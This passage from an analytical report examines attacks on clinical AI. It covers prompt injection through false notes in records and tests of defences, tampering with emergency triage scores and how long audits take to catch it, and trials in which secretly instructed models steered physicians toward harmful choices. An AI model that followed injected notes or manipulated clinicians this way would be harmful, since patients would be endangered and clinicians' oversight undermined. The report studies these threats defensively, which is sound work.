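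Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing the actions it is allowed to take. If it may order potassium, a false blood result can still lead it to order potassium for the wrong patient. A false summary would also pass, since writing summaries is the model's job. The security design in *TWINGUARD-LITE* (Chu and Islam, 2026) allows an action only if an explicit policy permits it, but Chu and Islam neither built nor tested that part. The case for permissions in clinical AI therefore rests here on reasoning, but it is strong because an agent without access to the ordering system can't place an order.

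### Separating instructions from data

The simplest way to separate instructions from data is to put markers around the record and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. In Sakib's experiments, markers did not work, and attacks became slightly more successful in four of the five systems tested. A warning in the instructions reduced the attack success rate from 29% to 20% for Qwen alone but made no difference to the team of Llama agents.

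A stronger method is to retrain the model to follow only instructions from a trusted part of its input. Sakib and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a model trained this way, in the Llama team. It lowered the attacks' success rate only from 61% to 55%, while accuracy on cases without an attack fell from 81% to 62%. Most of the attacks contained no instruction, so a model could ignore every command and still rely on the false note.

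Using a second model to look for and remove suspicious text worked better. PromptArmor, which does this, reduced the attack success rate to between 10% and 24%, depending on the system. Clusmann and colleagues tested a supervising model that looked for malicious content in the image and could replace the first model's answer, but it made no significant difference for three of their four models. An instruction to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%.

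Sakib and colleagues asked the models separately about the false notes that systems had followed. In 84% to 89% of these cases, the same model judged that the patient's findings did not support the note. The researchers built their own defence on this. One model sorts the sentences in the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgment may have influenced the answer, another model checks each one against the findings alone. The software deletes unsupported judgments and the system decides again.

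This reduced the success rate to between 4% and 7% on the exam cases and hardly changed accuracy on cases without an attack. It did less well on MPIB's open questions, where harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%. The check also depends on accurate findings. If an intruder has changed the lactate from 4.0 to 1.0, a note that advises sending the patient home will agree with the record and pass.

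### Checks before anything enters the record

Chu and Islam tested fixed rules that decide whether software may store a new fact about a patient. One rule rejects drugs, diagnoses and laboratory results that don't come from an approved source. Another rejects a drug that conflicts with one the patient already takes, and a third rejects data that belongs to another patient. In each run, they replayed real intensive care records with invented attacks mixed in, about 1,090 false entries among 29,000.

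The rules caught 90.5% of the false entries. A keyword filter caught 16%, because most false entries looked like ordinary facts, with no suspicious words. The rules wrongly rejected about nine of the 28,000 genuine entries per run, a far lower false-alarm rate than radiologists had with fake X-rays.

All of those mistakes came from a single rule against combining the heart drugs amiodarone and digoxin, which some patients in the data were taking together. The rule blocked about a third of the genuine entries that named either drug. A hospital would need rules for many more drug pairs, and the false alarms could add up quickly. When an entry conflicts with a rule, it might be better to ask a clinician than to reject the entry.

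The simulation did not run any language model, and it assumed that the software always correctly identified the patient each entry came from. The source rule checks only an entry's label. When the researchers allowed reference-library entries to carry forged labels marking them as genuine patient data, 92.9% of the poisoned entries got in. A label with a digital signature from the sending laboratory or device would be much harder to forge.

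## Emergency triage under small changes to its data

A false entry that gets past such checks can delay a patient's care as well as misdirect it. In emergency departments, a nurse sorts arriving patients by urgency, and in some departments software now recommends the order. If a seriously ill patient's risk score is near a cut-off, lowering it slightly can put them in a slower queue.

### From vital signs to a place in the queue

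Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe a tool that three emergency departments in one American health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. It takes the patient's age, sex and means of arrival, five vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. It uses these to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit them.

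The software converts these probabilities into a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery reaches a threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. For other patients, the probability of admission determines whether the level is 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation of the details that led to it, and can choose a different level. Patients at levels 1 and 2 get priority for immediate evaluation, and those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area. Level 3 patients typically wait longer.

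A typical radiology worklist program receives a copy of each new head CT, computes the probability of bleeding in the brain and moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list if the probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the scan keeps its place. The radiologist still reads every scan eventually.

After the three departments introduced the triage tool, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. These figures measure efficiency, not whether the levels were right. Some of the researchers work for the medical equipment companies Danaher and Radiometer.

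The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but incomplete. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and combined four that tested AI triage on adults in emergency departments. The pooled AUC (area under the curve) was 0.874, which means the software gives a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't about 87% of the time. A good AUC doesn't establish that the software does better than nurses at the threshold a hospital uses, or that patients benefit. The review projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases per 10,000 visits, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms, but these numbers come from a model with assumed thresholds.

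It is also unclear how many hospitals use such tools. In England, some parts of the NHS have begun using AI triage, but little is known about how it works in practice, according to RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most Chinese research is still confined to laboratory tests and small pilots. Ten of the 18 Shanghai nurses interviewed for the study had used AI triage, but it specifically recruited nurses who had used such systems or knew about them.

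### Why a low rank delays its own correction

Software that ranks patients also determines when a clinician looks at each one, whereas a doctor using software that advises on a skin lesion can look at the lesion and the advice together. Suppose 20 scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. If a scan showing a brain bleed is at the top of the list, the radiologist finds the bleed within six minutes. If it is at the bottom, the radiologist makes the same correct diagnosis after two hours, or later if new urgent scans are placed ahead of it.

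The emergency department has an earlier safeguard, because the triage nurse sees the patient before choosing a level. But if the nurse accepts a recommendation that understates the urgency, a doctor will examine the patient later. While the patient waits, staff may notice a collapse, but they are less likely to notice slow internal bleeding.

A patient's triage rank also depends on everyone else in the queue. An intruder could delay a patient without touching that patient's record, by making ten others look more urgent. An investigator who checked only the delayed patient's data would find it correct.

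### Four changes to one patient's triage

In an example with invented numbers, a 61-year-old man arrives short of breath with a blood oxygen saturation of 91%. The triage tool gives him a 12% chance of needing critical care and recommends level 2 because his risk is above the 10% threshold for that level. There are at least four ways to move him to level 3.

An intruder could change only this patient's oxygen reading, to 97%, before it reaches the model, which would then estimate his risk at 6%. The nurse who put the sensor on his finger may remember the true reading, unless a compromised monitor showed her the false one. The tool's explanation won't help her, because it would list his normal oxygen as a reason for the lower triage level.

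If the intruder instead raises the threshold to 15%, the patient's score stays at 12% but no longer qualifies him for level 2. The same happens to every patient with a score between 10% and 15%. Patients with higher scores still get level 2, so the tool appears to work. Monitoring the AUC would not reveal this change, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which the threshold does not affect.

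Altering the model's weights could make low oxygen affect triage less, either for everyone or only for men over 60. The explanation would again be misleading, since the software generates it from the altered model. Levin and colleagues' tool uses algorithms specific to each site, so a hospital probably couldn't check its weights against another hospital's and would need its own trusted record.

Finally, an attacker could change only the display. The database would still hold 12% and level 2, but the screen would show level 3 or list the man below less urgent patients. An audit of the stored scores would not reveal the change, so staff would have to compare the scores with the screen.

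### Small edits to health records

*Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested false input on a neural network that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die. The researchers could usually find a change to a patient's measurements that reversed the prediction. The most sensitive measurements were carbon dioxide in arterial blood, albumin (a blood protein) and glucose, taken close to the time of the prediction.

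Patients whose scores were already near the model's dividing line needed the smallest changes. This makes such an attack harder to recognise, because clinicians expect some mistakes in borderline cases. The researchers also suggest that doctors could use the method defensively, by repeating the tests to which a prediction is most sensitive.

*SurvAttack* (2024) is closer to triage because it targets how patients are ranked. The models it attacks estimate how soon something will happen to each patient, and hospitals can use such estimates to decide whom to treat first. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the model. The software proposes edits to a patient's record over time, then scores them by how much they affect the prediction, how hard they are to notice and whether they make clinical sense. The researchers report that these edits made the models' predictions worse. Because the edits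 are scored for clinical sense, a simple check for impossible values would probably not catch them.

A true statement can also change a patient's rank. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment by Philip Jarrett, Andrew Jamieson and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center. Using records from two American hospitals, they paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. Language models then chose which patient in each pair to see first. When given neutral clinical information, the models chose the patient who later got worse much more often than chance.

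The team then added one detail to that patient's summary. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department changed the model's choice for the worse in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Both figures are the highest across the models and hospitals. Stigmatising wording caused harmful changes more often than neutral wording of the same information, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change.

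This was a test of bias, not an attack, but it matters for security because an intruder could lower a patient's priority with a phrase that many real records contain, without changing any measurements. It is unclear how often this would succeed in a hospital, because the models chose between two patients rather than ranking a whole waiting room, and the results varied a lot between models.

### Under-triage in a simulated practice

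*Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, simulates administrative AI in a primary care practice with 1,000 synthetic patients. The software has five connected stages, including documentation and coding, and its output feeds back into later rounds. The researchers ran each of eight attack scenarios 100 times.

A single 10% change without feedback produced a total error of 0.39, practically indistinguishable from the 0.31 produced by accidental drift. A 1% change repeated over 100 rounds of feedback produced an error of 2.94. Compound growth gives a rough idea of why, since a value that grows by 1% a hundred times ends up 2.7 times as large, while one that grows by 10% once ends up only 1.1 times as large. The simulation measures error differently, though, and its result depends on how strongly its designers connected the stages. Errors might grow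 much less in a real practice where staff correct the record between rounds.

In a separate test, data poisoning led the simulated system to under-triage 11.7% of patients. The abstract doesn't give the increase over the same system without poisoning, which is needed to judge the attack's effect. Tools that nobody has attacked also under-triage patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports rates from 2% to 17.2% across its studies. In one study, the rate was 11%, or 14 of 126 assessments, none of which involved life-threatening symptoms. The definitions varied, so these figures are not a proper baseline for the simulation, but they suggest that a hospital could mistake a poisoned tool with an 11.7% rate for an ordinary mediocre one.

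Triage without AI is also an imperfect baseline. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites mis-triage rates of 14.5% to 33% in departments that use established triage systems, though mis-triage is a broader measure that can include patients ranked too high.

### A hypothetical attack on crisis triage

Abtahi and colleagues describe a crisis triage scenario involving software that helps allocate intensive care beds and ventilators when there aren't enough. An insider alters 300 to 500 records from past crises so that patients from certain groups appear less likely to survive or benefit from treatment. A model trained on these records then gives patients from those groups lower priority in the next crisis.

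The researchers argue that the attack would do the most harm when staff had the least time to check, and that people would blame the deaths on difficult decisions under pressure. They expect the attack to be detected only through a study of survival rates after the crisis. They give the time to detection as 6 to 12 months in the text but more than a year in the summary table. They call the context speculative and give the scenario their lowest confidence rating.

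They also argue that nobody could ethically test the software, because that would mean deliberately giving beds to the wrong patients. This seems too pessimistic, because a hospital can run invented or past cases through the software without allocating any beds, changing only the patient's group to see whether the priority changes. Jarrett's team tested language models in much this way. Such a test could miss a bias that appears only in combination with other details, but hospitals can run it before another pandemic.

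Abtahi and colleagues' main defence is to let staff override the software, with an audit after the crisis. They also suggest using MEDLEY to compare the crisis model with the pre-crisis version, but the two should disagree somewhat even without an attack, because a shortage changes who gets a bed. Human override may be weakest in this scenario, where a few exhausted clinicians have to decide about many patients.

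### How long a small loss of sensitivity can go unnoticed

Suppose an emergency department has 200 arrivals a day, of whom 10 are urgent. Its triage software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags nine urgent patients and misses one. It also raises 19 false alarms, for a total of 28 alerts a day. An intruder then reduces the sensitivity to 78%. The software now flags 7.8 urgent patients a day on average and misses 2.2.

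Misses have more than doubled, but total alerts have fallen only from 28 to 26.8. To notice the change from the number of alerts, the hospital has to distinguish a drop of 1.2 a day from chance. If alerts occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean. Over n days, the hospital expects 28n alerts with a standard deviation of √(28n), and the attack removes 1.2n of them. With an alarm set at three standard deviations, the expected drop reaches the alarm line when

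1.2n = 3√(28n), which gives n = 9 × 28 / 1.2² = 175 days.

By then the software has missed 210 more urgent patients than it normally would. If the hospital counts confirmed misses instead, it expects one a day, with a standard deviation of √n over n days. The same calculation gives n = 9 × 1 / 1.2², or 6.25 days, by which time there have been seven or eight extra misses. The excess is 1.2 a day in both cases, but it can be detected much sooner when the normal daily count is one rather than 28.

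Both calculations assume that the hospital knows its normal rates exactly and starts counting on the day of the attack. They give the time at which the average drop or rise reaches the alarm line, so the hospital would need longer in roughly half of cases. The estimate of about a week also assumes that staff identify every miss immediately, which no hospital can do.

Real alert counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because of weekends, holidays and flu. Visits to the three departments Levin and colleagues studied rose by 9.6% between the two periods they compared. If arrivals in the example rose by the same percentage, the corrupted software would produce 29.4 alerts a day, more than the 28 before the attack. Dividing alerts by arrivals would correct for the extra visits, but not for a change in how ill the patients are.

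The result also depends on false alarms staying at 19 a day. That is plausible if the intruder makes the model overlook certain urgent patients, but raising the alert threshold would also reduce false alarms. If they fell to 15 a day, total alerts would drop to 22.8 a day, and the hospital could notice the change in about nine days, after the model had missed 11 more urgent patients than usual. Counting alerts is therefore a reasonable way to detect a crude threshold change, but it works poorly for a targeted change to the weights or the input.

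### Seven years of wrong QRISK2 scores

The accidental errors in SystmOne's QRISK2 calculator lasted from 2009 to 2016, much longer than 175 days. Digital Health reported that the supplier, TPP, explained that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before it became part of SystmOne. Staff then made mistakes when matching QRISK2's codes to those in SystmOne, which used a different coding system. The calculation could therefore leave out a diagnosis that was correct in the patient's record.

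TPP's estimate works out to only about 100 affected patients in each of 2,600 practices. A doctor who saw a few slightly wrong scores among many correct ones would have had little reason to suspect a system-wide fault.

It isn't clear how the fault came to light. NHS England's letter to practices, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, credits TPP with identifying the errors but doesn't explain what made the company look. Practices learned the scale of the problem on 29 April, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. The first notice covered only scores since October 2015, but TPP later acknowledged that some problems went back to 2009. The earlier pop-up warnings suggest someone suspected a fault well before the tool went offline in May. The regulator had to direct TPP to disable the tool, and said it would investigate why the tool had stayed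 active so long.

The MHRA confirmed on 9 June that the problem was fixed. TPP had created new code mappings with help from the regulator and the NHS's information centre, and practices received lists of patients to review. The highest priority went to patients not taking statins whose new score had risen to 20% or more.

### Outcome audits

In an outcome audit, staff compare what the software predicted with what happened to patients. An emergency department could look for patients whom the software placed at level 3 or below and who then died in hospital, went to intensive care or needed emergency surgery. Hospitals already record these events. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* cites studies in which audits, continuous monitoring and feedback improved triage, although those studies concerned ordinary mistakes rather than sabotage.

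An audit can detect any of the four changes, wherever the fault lies in the system, if enough patients are harmed or nearly harmed. Detection will take longer than in the worked example. If the audit finds only one miss in five, detection takes 31 days instead of about a week, with about 38 extra misses, and any delay in confirming misses adds to both. Worklist software is easier to audit because the radiologist's report shows within hours whether a low-ranked scan contained a bleed.

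QRISK2 would have been much harder to audit this way. Its predictions cover ten years, so the full results for patients scored in 2009 would not have been available until 2019. The errors also went in both directions, so the average could have looked right.

A rise in missed cases doesn't prove that an intruder altered the data, because a software update or a new virus circulating among patients could also cause it. A statistical audit won't detect an attack on a single patient. Reviewers of individual cases may also reach the wrong conclusion if they rely on the altered record. If a breathless man's chart still shows a false oxygen level of 97%, a reviewer may decide that he deteriorated unpredictably and that the software worked correctly.

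### Replaying reference cases

A hospital can check the model itself faster by running a fixed set of reference cases through it every day. These are past or invented patients whose correct scores the hospital recorded when it accepted the software. A conventional risk model should give the same score for the same input every time, so even a small difference needs an explanation. A language model's output can vary from run to run, so the check has to allow for small differences, and an intruder could hide changes within that margin.

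The reference cases have to include patients whom a change would affect. If 3% of patients score between 10% and 15%, a random set of 50 has a 78% chance of including at least one who would reveal the raised threshold, and a set of 200 has a 99.8% chance. Deliberately choosing a few cases just above each threshold would be more efficient. The reference cases are also likely to reveal altered weights, unless the alteration affects only a rare kind of patient that the set leaves out. The hospital has to record new scores after every legitimate update, and if someone has tampered with the update, the wrong scores become the reference.

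Replay misses upstream tampering because it feeds each reference case's stored input directly to the model, bypassing the place where the change happens. When the test supplies an oxygen saturation of 91%, the model returns the expected score of 12%, even if an intruder changes every live reading of 91% to 97% before it reaches the model. A test that reads the score directly from the model will also miss a reordered display, because it bypasses the display.

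QRISK2 is a real example of this limit. Its formula was sound, so reference cases typed in by hand would probably have passed every day for seven years. Test patients stored as ordinary SystmOne records with coded diagnoses could have exposed the fault if their records contained some of the missing or mismatched codes.

Replaying a test case checks more of the system the earlier the case enters it. A department could connect one of its monitors to a device that simulates a patient's pulse and oxygen saturation, register a fictitious patient, and check which triage level appears on the nurse's screen. This tests the whole route from monitor to screen, but only for that monitor at that moment. If these tests and the daily replay both pass but audits keep finding more missed cases, staff should compare live readings with independent measurements and consider whether the mix of patients has changed.

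## Physicians advised by a model told to mislead them

Hospitals count on clinicians to catch bad advice that technical checks miss. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians do so by secretly instructing a language model to steer them towards harmful decisions, in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They posted the study as a preprint on medRxiv in October 2026, and it has not yet passed peer review, as Hudes notes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*

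### One model, two sets of instructions

The experiment involved 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain haemorrhages, head injuries and similar conditions. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases with help from a conversational model.

Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The researchers had instructed the model to steer physicians towards the correct option in the aligned condition and towards a harmful one in the adversarial condition. Expert consensus determined which options were correct and which were harmful.

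Physicians made the harmful choice in 2% of the targeted decisions with the aligned model and 49% with the adversarial one. The adjusted difference was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 43 to 51). Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. The remaining 15% and 26% of decisions were neither correct nor the targeted harmful choice.

With the adversarial model, 190 of the 225 physicians (84%) made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 (9%) with the aligned model. The study included 2,485 targeted decisions, about 11 per physician, or five or six in each condition if the total covers both. If each decision with the adversarial model had carried an independent 49% chance of harm, only about six physicians would have made no harmful decisions, but 35 made none. Some physicians may have been better at resisting, had easier cases, or made a sound decision early in a case that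 protected the later ones. Barrit and colleagues found no clear protection associated with clinical experience.

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation, so at least 47 of the 190 noticed something odd but did not suspect that anyone had set the model up to mislead them. They may have attributed what they noticed to ordinary language model errors.

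The abstract doesn't name the model, so a hospital can't tell from it whether its own assistant would follow such an instruction. It also doesn't give the order of the two conditions or when the researchers revealed the deception. Physicians who used the aligned model first might have trusted the adversarial one more, while those who started with bad advice might have stayed suspicious. A balanced order would average out these effects. If the researchers asked physicians whether they had noticed anything unusual only after revealing the deception, hindsight probably inflated the count of 49 who said they had.

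### From a secret instruction to a cyberattack

In this experiment, the researchers controlled the model and wrote its instructions. An attacker would first have to gain access to the settings of a hospital's assistant or manipulate it through hidden instructions in a document it reads. The results therefore apply to what could happen after a successful attack but don't show how likely one is. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, cautions that the study doesn't show that everyday tools are malicious.

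The 47-point difference is between a harmful assistant and a helpful one, which is the right comparison for a hospital whose helpful assistant has been corrupted. It doesn't measure how much worse a corrupted assistant is than none, since the abstract reports no condition in which physicians worked alone. Physicians working alone would probably have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time, so this second difference would be smaller than 47 points.

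The experiment probably overstated the effect for several reasons. When a real patient has a brain haemorrhage, nurses check the pupils every hour, a pharmacist reviews the drug orders, and a neurosurgeon may disagree with the plan. The doctor can also order another scan or see that the patient is getting worse. The simulated cases lacked these chances to discover a mistake. The physicians may also have taken less care because no patient could die. The 49% applies to decisions for which the researchers had picked out a harmful option, but many routine decisions in intensive care have no harmful option that looks reasonable.

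Other features probably made it too low. People who know that researchers will examine their decisions tend to be more careful than a tired doctor at four in the morning. These physicians were also working in their own field, while the doctor on call in a small hospital may know little about brain injuries and have nobody to ask. They had not spent months getting good advice from the same assistant, which is how trust would normally build. An intruder could also mislead a doctor in only one of every hundred decisions, leaving far fewer clues than a model that steers the doctor throughout a case.

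As far as the abstract describes it, the attack also did not change the facts of each case, so a suspicious physician could check the advice against the patient's actual results. That check would not have worked if the attack had falsified the results too.

The missing colleagues, tests and bedside signs probably matter most, particularly for decisions that can wait an hour. If so, the rate of completed harm in a hospital would be below 49%. But even if those safeguards stopped four out of five harmful decisions, the rate would still be about 10%, five times the rate with the aligned model without them.

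### Accepting a wrong recommendation

The simplest way for bad advice to cause harm is for a doctor to read it and follow it, which doesn't require a clever adversary. Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues studied this in a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

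According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy took part. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. It lists an enrolment of 50, so some physicians may have dropped out. Each participant diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, if they wished. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and planted clinically significant errors in the other group's suggestions. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

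The group with the planted errors scored significantly lower. A trial this small can usually detect only fairly large differences, so the effect was probably not trivial. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and the errors could mislead only those who did. If the other 30% were unaffected, the drop among physicians who read the suggestions was about 1.4 times the group's average.

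The result suggests that hospitals may not be able to solve the problem with a course. These physicians had completed one that covered how to evaluate a model's answers, and errors in the suggestions still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

Doctors followed wrong advice from computers before chatbots arrived. In a 2023 mammography study, Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists AI suggestions on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, wrong suggestions impaired radiologists at all levels of experience, and even the most experienced were not fully protected. The paper also cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether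 the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a radiologist. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be the same deference physicians show a confident colleague.

A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 had more encouraging results for experienced doctors. Orson Xu of Columbia University and his colleagues gave nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its answers in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

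This seems to conflict with the neurocritical care study, where experience gave no protection, but the two studies made different comparisons. Xu's team compared practising doctors with students and laypeople, whereas everyone in Barrit's study was a physician with relevant expertise. A physician looking at a rash can also check the explanation against it directly. That is harder with a treatment decision whose result would appear only hours later, especially when the model has been told to defend the wrong choice.

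### Trusting the absence of a warning

Automation bias also includes trusting software that gives no warning, and an intruder who suppresses a warning doesn't have to persuade anyone of anything.

This trust is reasonable most of the time. In the earlier triage example, the software flagged 28 of 200 arrivals a day and missed one urgent patient among the 172 it didn't flag. After the attack it missed 2.2 a day, so the risk for an unflagged patient rose from about 1 in 172 to about 1 in 79. A nurse who treated every unflagged patient as non-urgent would still be right almost 99% of the time, and would have no reason from experience to suspect that the absence of a flag had become less reliable.

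The randomised trials in this section all gave physicians wrong advice that they could read and reject. None removed a warning that should have been there, so their percentages can't be applied to missing warnings. The best medical evidence on missing warnings still comes from accidents, such as the faulty dose-checking software in South Korea. Doctors may find a missing warning harder to resist than bad advice, which at least gives them a claim to dispute.

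### Persuasion one step at a time

A conversational model can also lead a doctor to a decision the doctor would have rejected if asked directly. Suppose a patient becomes drowsy some days after an artery bursts in the brain. Narrowing of other arteries may be starving the brain of blood, in which case lowering the blood pressure would be dangerous. The doctor would probably object if the model proposed lowering it outright. The model could instead suggest that last night's sedative explains the drowsiness, then that a repeat scan can wait until morning, and finally that the blood pressure is a little high for a stable patient. Each suggestion is reasonable if the previous one was right, and the doctor has already accepted that one.

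Barrit and colleagues argue that dialogue makes conversational AI a distinct hazard, and the physicians in their study made decisions in sequence. But the study compared two sets of instructions for one conversational model. Measuring the effect of conversation would also require a group that received the same harmful recommendations as fixed text. Much of the 49% may have come from physicians simply accepting the recommendations, as in the Pakistani trial.

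Evidence from outside medicine suggests that people can be steered without resenting it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. The 233 participants rated four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, one had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and one had the same kind of instruction plus established influence tactics.

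The hidden instructions multiplied participants' odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. A fivefold increase in the odds would raise a 20% chance to 56%. The actual shifts reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

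Buying a fitness tracker takes no medical training, so the size of these shifts is weak evidence about doctors. The helpfulness ratings matter more for hospitals, which can easily use satisfaction surveys to monitor an assistant, because people in this experiment rated an adviser highly even though it misled them.

### For and against relying on human review

Human review makes good practical sense because clinicians can examine the patient, which gives them facts that an intruder in the network can't change. Someone also has to catch the errors that remain after a regulator or hospital tests a product. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises Price's argument that clinicians, in a "corrective role", remain the last line of defence under any system of oversight. Price notes that many smaller hospitals lack the staff and expertise to test AI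 themselves. At those hospitals, a doctor's judgment may be the only check.

Barrit's results can also be read as support for human review. If software had automatically carried out the adversarial model's choices, and the model had always aimed for the harmful option, all of the targeted decisions would have been harmful. About half were harmful when a physician decided, so by this rough estimate human review prevented half of the harm, even in a situation designed to defeat it.

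Physicians' judgment failed as a safeguard about half the time, which is too often to rely on it alone, particularly since most of the physicians who failed noticed nothing and so could not warn anyone else. Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and decision-making authority alone can't make conversational AI safe. Their evidence supports this for the kind of steering they tested, although a real hospital would add safeguards that their physicians lacked.

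Review may also be less thorough in practice than in a study. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes health insurers' staff who check the most complex recommendations, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the batch. The system then records a name and a time, as if a person had considered each case. Knight wrote the piece for CureIS Healthcare, a company with an interest in the subject, and acknowledges that clinical decisions come in lower volumes and allow closer examination. But she also cites a June 2026 article in *The Lancet*, which describes a human in the loop as often providing "symbolic reassurance rather than substantive protection".

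Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors argue that hospitals expect doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors but also hold them responsible for knowing when to ignore it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes him calling this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". An attack adds to that burden by making doctors responsible for catching manipulation designed to go unnoticed.

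Some critics object to human review for the opposite reason, that doctors make worse decisions than a good model would alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians reviewed up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. Medical Economics reports a similar argument based on a Microsoft system that was correct about four times as often as physicians on a set of 56 difficult cases. Those physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet, so the comparison favors the system. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both say that AI should support doctors rather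 than act on its own.

These findings don't refute the evidence on bad advice, since the same doctor can ignore a correct suggestion in one case and follow a wrong one in another. The difficulty is telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, and a remedy that makes doctors more suspicious of all advice will deprive some patients of the benefit of good advice.

### Warnings

Warnings have the most direct experimental support among the remedies. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the design was the same as in the earlier trial, but this one compared physicians who got a warning system with physicians who saw only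 the recommendations.

The warning system showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations, and gave each recommendation its own accuracy rating. The rating appeared as a number and a traffic light, and was calculated by averaging the output of three language models from different families. Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points in those cases.

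That is a useful improvement, though the interval is also consistent with a very small one, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two parts. The per-case rating is probably the more valuable part, because attacks are likely to be rare. Suppose an intruder corrupts 10 of 10,000 recommendations. A general warning that lowers the share of corrupted advice doctors follow from 49% to 29% would prevent two harmful decisions. If the warning also makes doctors reject one more in every 500 correct recommendations, they lose about 20 pieces of good advice. An accurate traffic light that turns red only for doubtful cases would avoid most of that loss.

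The light protects against an intruder only if it is independent of whatever the intruder has compromised. It could expose an attack on a single model, since the other three would not have received the secret instruction. It would fail if all four read the same falsified blood result, and an intruder who controlled the display could turn the light green. Also, no model defended the planted errors in the trial, whereas an adversarial model in conversation might give the doctor reasons to dismiss the red light.

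### Recording one's own judgment first

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before opening the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Xu's study indirectly supports this practice. Clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, and physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first. This is good evidence that the order matters, but the study tested skin diagnoses, with an AI that made mistakes without being told to mislead anyone.

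Some doctors already try to work this way. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically described thinking about the diagnosis first and then using a language model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The trainees may not succeed, given how few of Barrit's physicians knew that they were being steered.

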